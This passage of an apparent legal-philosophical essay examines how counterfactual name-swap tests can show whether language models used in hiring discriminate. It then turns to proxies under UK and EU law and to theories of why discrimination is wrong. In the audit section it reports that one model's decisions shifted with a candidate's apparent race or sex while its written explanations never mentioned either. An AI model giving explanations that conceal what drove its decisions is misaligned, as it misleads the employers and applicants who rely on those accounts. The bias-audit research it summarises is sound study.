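of cases, which is no more often than the woman's version differs from itself. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why. The expected rate of disagreement between the versions is the average of the two versions' disagreement with themselves, here 49 percent, plus the square of the difference in their chances. A ten-point difference adds only 0.1², or one percentage point.

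The direction of the changes is much more informative. In 30 percent of pairs only the man's version gets an invitation, and in 20 percent only the woman's does. With 100 runs of each version, this ten-point gap has a standard error of 7 points, so chance could easily explain it. With 400 runs of each version, which is feasible with a program but not with an employer, the standard error falls to 3.5 points and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

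*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) handles chance differently, by giving both versions the same seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. It also uses two names for each group, so that the effect of one unusual name is not mistaken for an effect of race.

### Names on résumés given to language models

Researchers have used this kind of test to repeat the classic résumé experiments with language models in place of employers. In the largest comparison of models, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs in the United States. Within a pair, only the name differed. The model had to answer yes or no to a telephone interview. A further test on 13 of the models used 48,048 pairs of men and women. These are five of the models, with gaps in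 percentage points:

| Model | White minus Black | Pairs with only the white name accepted | Pairs with only the Black name accepted | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |

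GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model to favour white names and the only one to favour men. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. In the gender test, ten of the 12 later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations and suspect that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models caused it. The later results cover enough models to be convincing, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from the earlier generation, and the experiment did not test the cause.

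The same candidate appears under both names, so the middle columns show which individual decisions changed. No study of human employers could provide this information. GPT-5.4-mini has almost no average gap, but it gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4 percent. It accepted about 78 percent of all candidates, so roughly one in six of the Black-named candidates it rejected would have got an interview under the white name in the pair. About the same share of rejected white-named candidates would have got one under the Black name.

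Some of those changes may have nothing to do with race. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treated each answer as fixed, but a model's answers can vary even at that setting, and swapping one Black name for another might also have changed some of them. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés under eight kinds of name, and ran each name twice to check for random variation. The wording varied slightly more between names than between two runs of the same name. The sentence assessing the candidate's fit for the job varied more than the factual sentences, which stayed largely stable. When a language model then made hiring decisions from the summaries, the name could change the result without consistently favouring any group. A rejected applicant could complain that such a result is arbitrary, but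 it would be good evidence of race discrimination only if names associated with her own race did worse over many runs.

### What realistic context does

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They used just over a hundred real information technology résumés and always told the models not to discriminate. Given little other information, the four inspectable models showed gaps of less than 2 points. When the researchers added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, one model's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. The three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Across the experiments,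 the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

Removing the praise for diversity from Meta's description made little difference to the gap. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed it, but telling them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought it back. The written reasoning did not help detect the gap. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of its explanations mentioned either.

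Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added membership of a college alumni network. The inspectable models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Removing names therefore does not always hide a candidate's race. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models assessing candidates for a Japanese company favoured women. Removing the name eliminated almost the whole effect, while telling the models to ignore the name did not. Presumably those applications contained few other clues to a candidate's sex.

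### Men's salaries and women's interviews

A large experiment from November 2026 seems to contradict all this. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the men's versions higher average estimates, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent.

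One of the five was GPT-4o-mini, which had favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers changed. Gao and colleagues changed only the name. Keita and colleagues also changed the title, the pronouns and some of the description. For example, a man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they varied the description separately from the name, title and pronouns. All four models they tested gave higher salaries when the description used masculine wording, whatever the candidate's name, title and pronouns. When the wording was the same, GPT-4o-mini's estimate in the recruiter's role was $329 lower for men than for women, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

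This does not remove the whole conflict, because the name, title and pronouns still added $911 to $1,208 to men's salaries for the other three models in that role. But salaries and interviews are different outputs. An employer can invite more women than men to interview and still pay the women less, and it seems a program can produce the same pattern.

Deciding whether to keep the wording the same when changing an applicant's sex raises the familiar problem of choosing a comparator. The wording has to stay the same to test whether the model responds to sex itself. But if men and women describe themselves differently, changing the wording along with sex is closer to what real applicants experience.

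Other details of the design affect the size of a gap. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 percent of Gao and colleagues' candidates, which leaves few near the borderline, where a name could matter. Karvonen and Marks's demand for the top 10 percent moves that borderline. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, found that swapping two of the possible answers changed between 0 and 73 percent of choices, depending on the model. They think that earlier audits of such models disagree partly because their methods differ. The choice of baseline also matters. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model rated an underqualified candidate lower under either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, a penalty that a comparison of the man with the woman could miss.

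These results are good evidence that a gap can appear, reverse or vanish when someone rewrites the instructions, so they can't safely be applied to a particular employer. A complainant needs a test of the system that assessed her, using her employer's instructions.

### When a proxy counts as the protected attribute

A test that varies only sex or race will miss a program that relies on a proxy, a neutral-looking trait that stands in for the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, which a trait has if it reveals the attribute, from proxy use, which occurs if the program's answer depends on that trait. For example, a photograph may reveal skin colour even if the program makes no use of it. An investigator can test for proxy use by running the program again with a different postcode, but needs other evidence to show what a postcode reveals.

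The legal consequences depend on how closely the trait used by the program is linked to the protected attribute. If the link is loose, the complaint is of indirect discrimination, and the employer can try to justify the practice. If the trait is inseparable from the attribute, using it can be direct discrimination, which an employer generally cannot justify. The Court of Justice of the European Union took this view of pregnancy and sex in *Dekker*.

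British courts require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected attribute. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool admitted people of state pension age free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age did not. The policy harmed only men, though not all of them. A postcode would rarely meet this standard, because its residents usually belong to more than one ethnic group.

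The European court has been less strict and less predictable. In *WABE* it accepted that a ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief at work could be direct religious discrimination, although someone might wear such a sign for political reasons. In *Jyske Finans*, as Weerts and colleagues noted in 2023, it found no direct ethnic discrimination when a lender demanded extra identification from an EU citizen born outside the EU. The court reasoned that country of birth does not determine ethnic origin.

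Several traits that are harmless on their own can combine into an exact proxy for sex. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Attendance there reveals little about a young applicant's sex, but a program that favours former pupils above a certain age favours only men. A program that learns from data can find such combinations without anyone noticing. Nobody yet knows how complicated a combination the courts would accept as inseparable from sex.

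Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, conclude that deleting the protected attribute does not protect a British employer from liability, because the program may use an exact proxy and the employer's intentions are irrelevant. They say much of the computing literature gives contrary advice because it focuses on US law.

Weerts and colleagues read the cases as requiring only that the proxy significantly influence the outcome, not that it decide it. They expect the less favourable treatment will usually be a lower score, so an investigator should compare the scores from the two runs as well as the decisions. A woman whose score rises from 40 to 55 when her sex is changed to male in the input may have a complaint even if the employer interviews only people who score above 60.

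### Does a program make discrimination easier to prove?

Kim and Eisler think, contrary to most legal scholars, that disparate impact, the US counterpart of indirect discrimination, is easier to prove against a program than against a manager. A program applies the same criteria to everyone, while a manager may judge the same résumé differently before and after lunch. A program is also a single practice that a complainant can identify, as US law requires. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court found no common practice behind the decisions of thousands of managers, but in *Mobley v. Workday* a federal court described the company's screening software as a "unified policy". Nobody can rerun a manager's decision with different criteria, but a complainant can run a less discriminatory version of a program and measure the difference.

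Kim and Eisler answer the objection that programs are black boxes by pointing out that people are too. A test can compare inputs and outputs without anyone understanding how one leads to the other. They think so few of these cases have succeeded because people lack information. Applicants often do not know that a program assessed them, and they see only their own result. Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected every time, once in under an hour. Kim and Eisler would let testers submit fictitious applications and sue over what they find, require employers to report results by group, and give regulators a right to audit.

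Other scholars doubt that existing law is enough because of the same lack of information. Pauline Kim has called disparate impact a poor fit for data-driven decisions, and Ifeoma Ajunwa argues that trade secrecy obstructs claims. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) adds that a complainant who must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists may in effect have to build a model as good as the company's, with less money, expertise and knowledge of the system. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) also lists opacity as an obstacle for people who must first show that a neutral rule harms a protected group. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the people a program harms may not match any group the law protects, a problem that better access would not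 solve.

Kim and Eisler are right that a program is easier to test than a manager, but they make the testing sound too easy. They call a program's outputs deterministic, and although they concede that language models vary, they argue that the overall pattern stays stable. The pattern is stable only as long as the model and its instructions stay the same. Someone who tested one of Karvonen and Marks's models without the employer's description of itself might have found almost no difference in treatment. The developer may also retire the model before a court hears the complainant's case. Keita and colleagues could not include GPT-3.5 in their follow-up for this reason.

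The two sides also differ less than they seem to. Compulsory reporting and audit rights would be new law even if the definition of discrimination stayed the same. Reports of results by group would help to show disparate impact, but an applicant could not learn from them whether her own result depended on her race.

To run this test, she needs the ability to query the system, the instructions the employer gave it and perhaps an anonymised sample of other applications. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists these as the likely minimum for reproducing such a claim. The employer must also have kept the version of the system that assessed her. An expert could then run her application hundreds of times under her own name, other names associated with her race and names associated with another. The employer could run the same test in its defence. If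 the results did not differ, it would have good evidence that the system had not responded to her name, but it would still have to address whether the system had responded to her postcode.

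## From a difference in treatment to a finding of wrongful discrimination

Even if an expert's test, or some better method, settled the hypothetical question beyond doubt, we would still not know whether the employer had wronged the complainant. An employer can discriminate against someone who would have failed anyway. It can also treat someone differently because of a protected attribute without doing anything wrong.

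### Rejected as a woman, unqualified anyway

A haulage firm needs a lorry driver. The manager opens an application, sees that it comes from a woman and throws it away because he does not want women driving his lorries. If he had read on, he would have found that she has no lorry licence, and he would have rejected a man without one too. He would therefore have made the same decision if she had been a man, so by the but-for test, her sex did not cause the rejection.

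Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, a manager fires a woman because she is a woman, but a more senior manager would have fired her anyway for giving trade secrets to a competitor. In the lorry driver's case, the missing licence was not a but-for cause either, because the manager would have rejected her for being a woman even if she had held a licence.

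The manager's reasons are more informative. Imagine three managers, each of whom would have rejected both an unlicensed man and a licensed woman:

| What the manager did | Would he have hired her had she been a man? | Was her sex a reason? | Was it the only reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw that she was a woman and read no further | no | yes | yes |
| Read everything and held both facts against her | no | yes | no |
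| Checked licences first and never noticed her sex | no | no | no |

The but-for test cannot distinguish between these managers. A defender of the test could assume that the manager who read no further would still not have looked at the licence had she been a man, so a man would have got through to the next stage. But this assumption does not help with the manager who considered both facts. We can say that he discriminated only if we count her sex as a contributing reason, which he acted on even though the other reason would have been enough.

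The legal philosopher John Gardner thinks that whether an act is discriminatory depends on the decision-maker's actual reason. In *Discrimination: The Good, the Bad, and the Wrongful*, he also argues that an action is justifiable if there is a good enough reason for it, but justified only if the person acted for that reason. He imagines a woman who stabs her former husband out of hatred, unaware that he is about to stab her. Self-defence would have been a good reason, but it was not her reason. Likewise, the missing licence would have been a good reason to reject the driver, but the manager who threw away her application didn't know about it.

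The firm may reply that she lost nothing, since she could not have had the job. This is a good argument for reducing what the firm owes her, but it does little to show that the firm did not discriminate.

### Sole, effective and motivating causes

In Britain, race can be one of several reasons for the treatment, provided that it had "a significant influence on the outcome", as the House of Lords put it in *Nagarajan*. In August 2026 the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the same approach applies to part-time workers. Separate regulations protect these workers less fully, since they generally need a real full-time comparator and an employer can justify even direct discrimination against them.

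The case was *Augustine v Data Cars Limited* (2026). Warren Augustine was a private hire driver who worked 34.8 hours a week on average. Data Cars charged every driver £148 a week for access to its booking system, however long they worked. Per hour, the fee came to:

| Driver | Hours a week | Fee per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Augustine | 34.8 | £4.25 |
| Average driver, treated as full-time | 43.17 | £3.43 |
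| Augustine's comparator | over 90 | under £1.65 |

The average full-time driver also paid more per hour than the comparator, so the Employment Appeal Tribunal could not say that Augustine paid more solely because he was part-time. The Tribunal and most of the Court of Appeal thought part-time status should not have to be the sole reason, but both courts felt bound by a 2007 Scottish decision that required it to be, and Augustine lost in both.

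All five Supreme Court justices allowed his appeal. Lady Simler, who wrote the judgment, held that part-time status must be an effective cause of the treatment but need not be the only one. The European agreement behind the regulations forbids worse treatment of people "solely because they work part time". She left open what that means, because the British regulations do not contain the word "solely". They use "on the ground that", which courts had already interpreted in other discrimination cases. Other causes can still affect whether the treatment was justified, which Data Cars had not argued, or how much compensation is due. Augustine's part-time status caused the difference of 82 pence an hour between him and the average full-time driver. The comparator's unusually long hours explain the rest of the gap, and a tribunal could take them into account when deciding the award.

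Lady Simler imagined an employer who denies a benefit to "women over 6 feet tall". This is sex discrimination even though a tall woman loses the benefit because of both her sex and her height. Her sex is still a but-for cause, because a man of the same height would have received the benefit. A sole-cause test is stricter than the but-for test, so rejecting it does not by itself decide the lorry driver's case, where either fact was enough. The older phrase, "significant influence", covers the lorry driver more clearly, because her sex was the only thing that influenced the manager, who read no further.

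The United States has a more explicit rule for such cases. After *Price Waterhouse*, brought by the accountant Ann Hopkins, an employer could escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without the discriminatory motive. Congress changed this in 1991, as the US Department of Justice's *Desert Palace, Inc. v. Costa* brief explains. Under the EEOC's text of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, a complainant now proves an unlawful practice by showing that sex or another protected attribute was "a motivating factor", even if there were others. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court cannot award damages or order it to hire the complainant. The court can still declare that the employer broke the law, issue some kinds of injunction and award legal fees.

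The lorry driver could therefore win her case and receive no damages. The answer to the hypothetical question now affects only what she gets, not whether the firm is liable, and the firm has to prove that answer. *Carson*'s formula does not fit these claims because it makes that question the central issue.

The motivating-factor rule does not apply to employees who allege retaliation for complaining about discrimination. The Supreme Court decided in *Nassar* (2013) that they must still prove but-for causation. Justice Ginsburg objected in her dissent that this separates two protections that employees often invoke together. Complainants also have to raise the motivating-factor argument in the trial court. In *Jawan Tarquinii v. Hung Cao* (published by Counsel Stack), a federal appeals court refused to consider the argument because Tarquinii had not done so.

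### Casting Othello

A white actor auditions for Othello, and the director rejects him because she wants a Black actor. She would have considered him if he had been Black, so she clearly treated him differently because of his race, but few people would say that she wronged him.

The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) use this role as an example of a lawful exception. An employer may require a particular race, sex or other protected attribute if the requirement is crucial to the job, is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim and is not a pretext. The employer has to show that the exception applies. The corresponding exception in Title VII covers religion, sex and national origin but not race, so an American theatre could not rely on it here, even though the decision and the counterfactual are the same.

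Whether or not we say that the director discriminated, we need something other than the counterfactual to distinguish her from the haulage manager. If "discrimination" is a thick concept, as Kohler-Hausmann argues, the word already implies that an act is wrong, and someone could say that the director didn't discriminate at all. Gardner prefers a neutral definition, under which the director discriminates but may be right to do so.

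It is not enough that race is relevant to the director's aims. A restaurant owner with racist customers may lose money by hiring Black waiters, so race is relevant to his aim of making a profit. But his reason depends on the customers' prejudice, whereas the director's depends on the character she wants to portray. If she refused to cast a Black Hamlet because audiences would stay away, her reason would be more like the restaurant owner's.

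### When the generalisation is true

Statistical discrimination means using facts about a group to judge a member the decision-maker knows too little about. It does not require dislike of the group. Suppose a small firm wants to avoid employees who will take long leave within two years. It correctly estimates that 20 of every 100 women who apply will do so, compared with 4 of every 100 men, so it hires only men. It would have hired any of these women if she had been a man with the same record.

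The firm's estimate is accurate, but 80 of the 100 women would not have taken long leave. Mistakes of this kind matter, but they cannot be the whole objection, because a firm that requires a degree may also reject many people who could do the job, and most of us don't consider that wrong in the same way.

A man with a 20 percent chance of taking long leave would be the wrong comparator. The firm might argue for him because it would have rejected him too, so perhaps it treats everyone with the same risk alike. But the firm got the 20 percent from the woman's sex. Copying it into the comparator would hide the use of sex, just as copying Omi's supposed inflexibility would have hidden the use of her disability.

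In *Manhart* (1978), a Los Angeles employer made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court held this unlawful even though the generalisation was true. As *Discrimination at a Distance* notes, the Court applied a "simple test" of whether the employer treated a person "in a manner which but for that person's sex would be different". The test explains why this was sex discrimination under the statute, but not why an employer should have to ignore a true and useful fact.

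Gardner's explanation is that we should sometimes exclude valid reasons from consideration, and that societies may choose which ones through their laws. The small firm does have a reason to avoid the cost of long leave. But if every firm acts on it, women everywhere lose work and experience, including those who never take leave. If the law excludes that reason, each firm must bear some cost for a disadvantage it may not have created.

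Gardner's account fits the law well, since the American and British rules on casting exclude different reasons. It gives less support to a woman in a country with no such rule who says that the firm ought to have ignored her sex even though nobody required it to. He leaves room for exceptions, though, saying only that wrongful discrimination is "normally" wrong because a society has prohibited it.

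### Is the comparator part of the wrong?

These cases raise the question of whether the comparator defines the wrong or is only evidence of it. If it defines the wrong, discriminating against someone means treating her worse than someone else, and she has no complaint unless there is a real or hypothetical person who is treated better. If it is only evidence, the wrong is something else, perhaps the employer's reasons, and the comparator helps us identify it.

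Andrew Altman defended the first view in an earlier entry on discrimination in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a state educates its white citizens but not its Black ones, it discriminates whether or not it owed anyone an education. If it did owe them one, it also commits a second wrong, regardless of how it treats white people. The philosopher Nethanel Lipshitz goes further in *Episode 129* of the podcast Elucidations. He holds that giving others an advantage and withholding it from you is enough for wrongful discrimination, whatever the reason or your group. This would make the director's treatment of the white actor wrongful, unless a difference in suitability for the role means she did not treat him unequally.

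Although Campbell and Smith cited Gardner in defence of comparison, he rejects the need for a comparator. He imagines that Robinson Crusoe refuses to work with Friday, the only other person on the island, because Friday is Black. This is discrimination even though Crusoe treats nobody better. We can ask whether Crusoe would have worked with a white Friday, but only to find out why he refused. Gardner regards the two questions as "near enough" the same. They differ in the haulage firm example, where the manager would have rejected an unlicensed man but rejected this woman because of her sex.

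Ordinary usage seems to fit Gardner's view better. In *What is the folk concept of discrimination?*, Lippert-Rasmussen, Serritzlew and colleagues (2024) found, to their surprise, that people were more inclined to call a situation discriminatory when it had no comparator. But they describe their overall results as mixed, and a survey of how people use a word cannot show what makes the conduct wrong.

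### Harm

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and that this harm matters more when it falls on people who are already badly off. Many small acts of discrimination can together keep a group disadvantaged.

We usually measure harm by comparing how someone fares with how she would otherwise have fared. On this view, the relevant comparison is between the complainant and herself. A man who got the job she was denied is evidence of what she lost, but she could have suffered the same loss if he did not exist.

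Discrimination can apparently be wrong without harming anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman whose employer fires her out of sexism but convincingly blames her performance. She soon finds a better-paid job, nobody ever learns the real reason, and the dismissal does not affect the position of women in general. One could answer that losing that particular job still harmed her in one respect. That answer is harder to give for the lorry driver, who could not have had the job at all without a licence.

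Lippert-Rasmussen can say that such a manager has a bad character but has done nothing wrong. That is consistent, but it is an odd way to describe someone who throws away an application because a woman wrote it. The philosopher Richard Arneson suggests a better reply. He argues that everyone should follow a rule against discrimination because people who make exceptions for apparently harmless cases will often misjudge them. This gives the manager a reason not to discriminate, though one that is mostly about other people.

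### Demeaning treatment

Deborah Hellman argues that direct discrimination is wrong when it demeans someone, that is, when it expresses a denial of her equal worth and comes from someone with power over her. What an act expresses depends on history and social convention, not on what the decision-maker intended or how the victim felt. An employer who dismisses women demeans them because there is a long history of treating women as inferior. Dismissing people with three-syllable surnames is unfair, but they have no such history. On this view, the white actor has little to complain about, because refusing him the part of Othello does not mark white people as inferior.

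Here too, the comparator is only evidence. Equal worth is a comparative idea, but an employer can deny a woman's equal worth without treating a particular man better than her. The rules for Jonker's cheerleaders could be demeaning even if a male cheerleader would have had to follow them too.

Critics doubt that social meaning matters in itself. Suppose a tourist uses an insulting word without knowing what it means, and nobody is hurt. The word still has its conventional meaning, but it is hard to say what the tourist did wrong. If we add that someone was hurt, or that the tourist should have known, then the harm or the carelessness seems to explain the wrong. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni answers that a demeaning act can damage the relationship between two people in a way that other harms do not. This answer works better for open insults than for the sexist employer who hides his motive,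 because everyone thinks he fired the woman for poor work.

### Denied freedoms

Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination can be wrong for several reasons. It can keep a group in a lower social position, or deny people something they need to take part in society as equals. It can also deny them what she calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide where to work, where to live and how to present themselves without always having to count their sex or race as a disadvantage. People have a right to this freedom unless exercising it would burden others too much.

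Deliberative freedom explains the case of the small firm with accurate statistics well. A woman who applies there has to take into account the assumption that she will take leave, whatever her own plans are. Moreau thinks that a loss of freedom is more likely to violate someone's right when it reflects other people's assumptions about her instead of her own choices. The woman bears that burden even if the firm's estimate is accurate, though the firm can still argue that ignoring the risk would cost it too much.

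The woman can establish this wrong without being worse off than a particular man, so a comparator is evidence of the burden and not part of its definition. Moreau's other explanations depend more on comparison, because a group can have a lower position only in relation to another group. But that comparison is between groups and still doesn't require a matched individual.

The loss of deliberative freedom may not be a separate wrong. If only one employer dislikes a woman's surname, she won't have to think about it whenever she plans her life. She may have to think about her sex that often, because many employers, landlords and others hold it against her. Hellman and others therefore suspect that the loss of freedom is wrong only because it contributes to women's lower social position. If they are right, one of Moreau's explanations accounts for much of what the others are meant to explain.

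### Disrespect in the decision itself

None of these accounts explains very well what the haulage manager did wrong, since he caused no loss and might not have mentioned sex in his rejection letter. Benjamin Eidelson's theory explains it better. He argues that people show disrespect when they fail to give someone's interests the weight those interests deserve. The manager treated the woman's sex as a reason to disregard her interest in the job, which was disrespectful whether or not she had a licence. His fault was in how he weighed people's interests, which a comparator can help reveal.

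On this theory, whether an act is wrong depends on its motive. Many philosophers think a bad motive reflects on the person but does not make an otherwise permissible act wrong. If you save a drowning child only for the reward, you have still done the right thing. By the same reasoning, the firm was entitled to reject an unlicensed driver, even though the manager did so for a bad reason. T. M. Scanlon has argued for this general view but treats discrimination as an exception. Employers have wide discretion over whom they hire, and their reasons can determine whether they have abused it.

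### An employer with a prejudice for everyone

A sales manager never promotes anyone. He turns women down because he thinks they are too emotional to lead, and men because he thinks they will leave for a competitor. A woman with an excellent record asks for promotion and he refuses. If she had been a man with the same record, he would still have refused, but for the other reason.

The sales manager differs from the supervisor who was "obnoxious to men and women alike", because he has to know an employee's sex before he knows which prejudice to apply. Under Gorsuch's reasoning about Hannah and Bob in *Bostock*, the sales manager discriminates against both sexes.

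In *Can Employers Discriminate without Treating Some Employees Worse Than Others?*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that someone can discriminate without treating anyone, actual or hypothetical, better than the victim. He still thinks discrimination is comparative in some less simple way. The sales manager's discrimination would be exposed by comparing the complainant with herself with her sex concealed, instead of with a man. If the manager assessed the same record without knowing the employee's sex, he could not apply his prejudice and might approve the promotion.

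The wording of the law may determine whether she can use that comparison. A British tribunal could start with the manager's reason, as *Shamoon* allows, but under section 13 of the *Equality Act 2010* it would still have to say which "others" he treats or would treat better. The US motivating-factor rule suits her better. To avoid damages, the employer must prove that it would have refused her "in the absence of the impermissible motivating factor". On a literal reading, the court must imagine a manager who ignores her sex, not one dealing with a man, so the manager's prejudice against men would not help the employer.
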